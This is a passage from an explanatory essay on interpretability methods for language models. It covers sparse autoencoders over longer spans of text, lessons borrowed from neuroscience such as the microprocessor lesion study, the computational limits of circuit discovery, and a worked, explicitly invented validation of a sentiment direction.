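Here a_t is the latent's new activity and λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each latent. With λ = 0.5, a token's contribution halves at every step, and with λ = 0.99 it takes about 69 tokens to halve. Most latents were fast. The slowest 1% carried the topic of the text, and a probe using latents chosen only for their slowness identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe using latents chosen with subject labels.

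A simpler option is to average the activations over a stretch of text and train the SAE on the average. Much like a firing rate computed from spikes, the average discards the order of its parts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages over a whole turn of a conversation. In one turn, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE's active latents included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this type, while an ordinary SAE's active latents covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. The researchers chose this example by hand, and the latent might respond to puzzles that models usually get wrong rather than to wrong answers. Testing it on the same sentence with the right answer, 88, would help distinguish these possibilities.

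*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic comparison, using chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% had a stable meaning beyond particular words or punctuation, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. The researchers also tested whether latents could detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the chunk latents still detected 66% of cases, while the ordinary latents detected less than 5%.

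Averages also have weaknesses as units. The SAE trained by Der and colleagues reconstructed turn averages well, but on single tokens its error was 1.8 times the squared length of the vectors, worse than outputting zeros. Attention also gives some positions much more weight than others. Der and colleagues cite work in which the full stop at the end of a sentence held a summary of the sentence that other positions lacked. A plain average may therefore describe a passage well without matching anything that a later component receives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that these designs "change the candidate unit of analysis", so a claim about a unit has to state how much text it covers.

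### How much should interpretability borrow?

Some researchers think interpretability lost time by overlooking what neuroscientists already knew. Computational neuroscientists were familiar with mixed selectivity, sparse coding and the geometry of population activity before interpretability researchers needed these ideas. Lubana and colleagues, for example, describe how recordings from large populations of neurons led neuroscientists to question the idea of independent units with one meaning each, and to build methods around the behaviour they wanted to explain. They think interpretability faces the same choice with SAEs.

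Others doubt that neuroscience contributed much theory. Ideas such as distributed representation date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI research overlapped heavily, so they can't be credited to neuroscience alone. Switching off a part to see what changes is also a basic step in almost any experimental science.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) favours borrowing from neuroscience, but recommends starting with behaviour. It discusses work by McCoy and colleagues on how language models solve simple ciphers. A researcher who expects a general decoding circuit may search for something that isn't there, because a model trained to predict text may tend to give answers that are probable as text. People have a very different history, so studying how they solve the same cipher would call for a different starting point.

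*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, is more pessimistic about the tools themselves. It argues that interventions can lead researchers to assign a function to the wrong part of a network, and that a low-dimensional summary can fit the data it came from but fail on new data. On this view, the failures found in artificial networks should also worry neuroscientists, who use the same tools on systems they can't check.

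### A microprocessor with known workings

Jonas and Kording (2017) had earlier tried those tools on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

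They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Each of these does a small job, such as part of an addition, that the unaffected games happened not to need, but a lesion study might call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

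Tuning curves were just as misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of these transistors was directly involved in setting it. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components worked better. Some components followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on those signals, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information.

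The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also call their use of the methods naive and warn against generalizing from chips to brains. Still, the lesions were cleaner than any in an animal, and their effects were real. An engineer would explain the chip using registers and adders, each made of many transistors, so a part can pass a causal test and still be at the wrong level to explain the system.

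Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known before trusting them on systems whose workings are unknown. In interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues provide such a test with artificial features, and Liu and Chen provide one with planted pathways.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace each other, so a complete account would have to consider combinations. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked how many experiments this could take, for example to find the smallest set of neurons that keeps a behaviour going when all the others are silent. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ sets, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

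Ramaswamy had to show that no shortcut exists here, because a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A road map contains an enormous number of routes, for example, yet software finds the shortest one quickly. The proof converts a problem that computer scientists already consider hard into a neural circuit, so that anyone who could always answer the question about the circuit quickly could also solve the original problem quickly. Ramaswamy concludes that some circuits need exponentially many experiments, even when the complete wiring is known, unless P = NP. That would mean every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable, which most computer scientists doubt. Strictly, ruling out everything short of exponential growth takes a somewhat stronger assumption, which is also widely believed.

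A second obstacle for animals is that most species have more neurons than seconds in their lives, so even one experiment per neuron would take too long. This is much less of a problem for language models. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and at 1,000 runs per second a researcher could switch off each of them in under a minute and every pair in about eight days. All groups of three would take about 265 years, and larger models have far more neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the first obstacle for artificial networks, and The Transmitter's essay notes that it affects even approximate understanding.

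These proofs concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to analyse than the circuits in the proofs, though nobody has shown that it is. The proofs also concern complete understanding. A claim about one direction and one behaviour needs far fewer experiments, provided the researcher states exactly what it covers.

### Stating a claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues want every claim about a linear representation to name its model, location, feature and data. The feature needs a definition that determines the right answer for every input, because studies often use one word for different things. For example, one study of "gender" compared words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at bias in sentences about nurses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that "feature" can mean either a property of the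 input or the part of the network that carries it. A researcher can be right about the property but wrong about which part of the network carries it.

Researchers must also state whether the claim is about how the representation forms or how the model uses it. If it is about use, they must specify the intervention that would test it.

A significance test alone would be a weak substitute, because rejecting the hypothesis that activations follow a simple random distribution shows that they have structure, but not that the structure is linear. A result also does not carry over to a new model, since different training data or a different design could produce different representations. By this standard, the existing evidence on sentiment supports several separate claims. Lee and colleagues list a study by Tigges and colleagues on film reviews in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, and another by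 Turner and colleagues on shifting text from negative to positive in four other models.

### Sentiment as a direction

The following example takes the claim that a model represents sentiment as a direction through a full validation. The model and the numbers are invented, except where a published study is named. The activation vectors have 4,096 entries, and a team of researchers begins with this claim:

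*In this model, after layer 16, the activations at the tokens of an English text extend further along one direction if the text is positive than if it is negative. The model uses this when someone asks whether the text is positive.*

The team computes the direction v from 6,000 film reviews by subtracting the average activation on the negative reviews from the average on the positive ones and scaling the result to length one. It uses another 2,000 film reviews to make all other choices. For testing, it sets aside 2,000 new film reviews, 2,000 product reviews and 2,000 news reports, and half of each set is positive. Before looking at these, it writes down which results would refute the claim.

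| Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| Decode sentiment from the average projection onto v | Accuracy is below 90% |
| Repeat the search in 99 networks with random weights | Any of them does as well |
| Compare the decoder's errors with the model's | The model does equally well whether the decoder is right or wrong |
| Swap the projections of a positive and a negative text | Fewer than 80% of answers switch, or a random change of the same size does as well |
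| Ask an unrelated question after the swap | More than 10% of answers change |
| Remove the direction | Accuracy falls no more than after random changes of the same size |
| Repeat on product reviews and news reports | Either misses any of these limits |

The team also runs the decoding and swapping tests on the rival units. For the film reviews, it gets these results:

| Candidate unit | Decoding accuracy | Answers switched |
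|---|---|---|
| Norm | 54% | 2% |
| Best single neuron | 71% | 5% |
| Best SAE latent | 84% | 37% |
| One direction | 93% | 88% |
| Three directions | 94% | 90% |
| Whole vector | 95% | 96% |

The norm and the single neuron fail both tests. The best latent predicts sentiment fairly well but has limited influence, perhaps because other latents also carry part of the sentiment. Three directions do only slightly better than one, so the single direction is preferable because it is simpler.

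The best of the 99 random networks reaches 81%, which gives a p-value of 1/100. It scores this high because even random layers pass on words such as "awful". The team therefore repeats the comparison on reviews without obviously positive or negative words. The real network still reaches 91%, while the best random one falls to 57%.

The next test compares the decoder's errors with the model's. The model answers 1,840 of the 2,000 questions correctly, or 92%. When the decoder is right, the model is right 97% of the time (1,800 of 1,860), and when the decoder is wrong, only 29% of the time (40 of 140). If their errors were unrelated, the model would be right 92% of the time in both cases. But ambiguous reviews could mislead both, so the team needs an intervention to settle whether the model uses the direction.

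For the swap, the team pairs a positive review with a negative one and shifts the first review's activation at every token along v, by the difference between the two reviews' average projections. This switches 88% of the answers. Even swapping the whole vector switches only 55% if done at the last token alone, because later layers can still get the sentiment from the earlier tokens. The model's answers about the film's genre stay the same 97% of the time, so the swap doesn't simply disrupt the model.

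The most effective of 99 random directions switches 7% of answers. The team compares against the strongest random direction because an average would hide how large an effect one can have by chance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), for example, reports that steering two Qwen2.5 models along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotion had less effect than steering along the strongest random direction. The emotion direction exceeded the random ones only after the researchers removed some of its noise.

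Removing the direction lowers the model's accuracy from 92% to 64%. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a similar direction from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on sentiment by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions of the same length lowered it by at most 0.88 points in any of three models. This comparison is a weak test because removing a direction changes a vector only by its projection onto that direction, and the typical projection onto a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64 of the vector's norm. The projection onto a meaningful direction may be much larger, in which case removing it disturbs the model more, whatever it represents. The team therefore makes random changes as large as the change from removing the real direction, and accuracy never falls below 89%.

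The remaining 64% is better than guessing, so the model must have some other source of information about sentiment. This doesn't refute the claim, which is only that the model uses the direction.

The direction passes every test on product reviews, where decoding accuracy is 91% and swapping changes 84% of the answers. It fails on news reports, where decoding accuracy is 68% and swapping changes only 24% of the answers. The model still answers 90% of the news questions correctly, so it mostly distinguishes good news from bad without using this direction. It may represent bad events and negative opinions differently. A report of a factory closing, for example, describes a bad event without expressing anyone's opinion.

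The claim about English text in general is therefore false, and the team has to narrow it:

*In this model, after layer 16, one direction carries whether an English review of a film or product is favourable, and the model uses it when asked about the reviewer's opinion.*

The team might prefer to save the wider claim by adding directions. With two more, found using some of the news reports, the set reaches 92% accuracy and switches 83% of answers on those reports. On new reports, the figures fall to 85% and 61%, both below the original limits. The extra directions partly fitted quirks of the first reports, so the team can publish them only as a lead for further work.

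Real models may well behave like this. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative versions of the same event. It separates a direction that all the comparisons share from a remainder that depends on how the text uses the sentiment. It argues that this remainder is structured rather than noise.

### Can several units be right at once?

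Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network. Sharkey and colleagues suggest this assumption when they describe the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints". Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only real one. A single event at one level, such as a neuron firing, is produced by a whole mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps them explain, predict and intervene for a given purpose.

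There is a strong practical case for choosing the unit to suit the question. Mueller and colleagues point out that neurons are already part of the network, so a researcher can test all of them one by one without training anything extra. Directions that combine neurons often match human concepts better, but finding them takes an additional tool, which can introduce errors. In the sentiment example, the direction is the best unit for changing the model's answer. SAE latents might be more useful for finding out whether the acting or the plot made a review favourable, and someone who wanted to know which weights produce the direction would have to look at neurons.

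An analyst could defend any unit by saying that it serves a different purpose. But two descriptions may conflict, and then an experiment should decide between them. Suppose an SAE has a latent for favourable film reviews, with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), and another for favourable product reviews, with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). One analyst says that the model uses both latents, and another says that it uses only their shared direction, (1, 0, 0). The second analyst must predict that changing only the second entry of the activation vector has no effect.

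If the model's answer about the reviewer's opinion stays the same, the shared direction is enough to account for that behaviour. If the change makes the model describe a film as a kettle, the difference between the latents matters for another behaviour. If both happen, each description would be right for its own behaviour, though either could have failed the test.

This tolerance should not extend to labels that don't help predict behavior in new conditions. In the microprocessor, transistors and registers are both good units of explanation because an engineer can use either to predict what the chip will do when it runs a new program. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" fits the three games in the experiment just as well, but it doesn't help predict what that transistor would do in a fourth.
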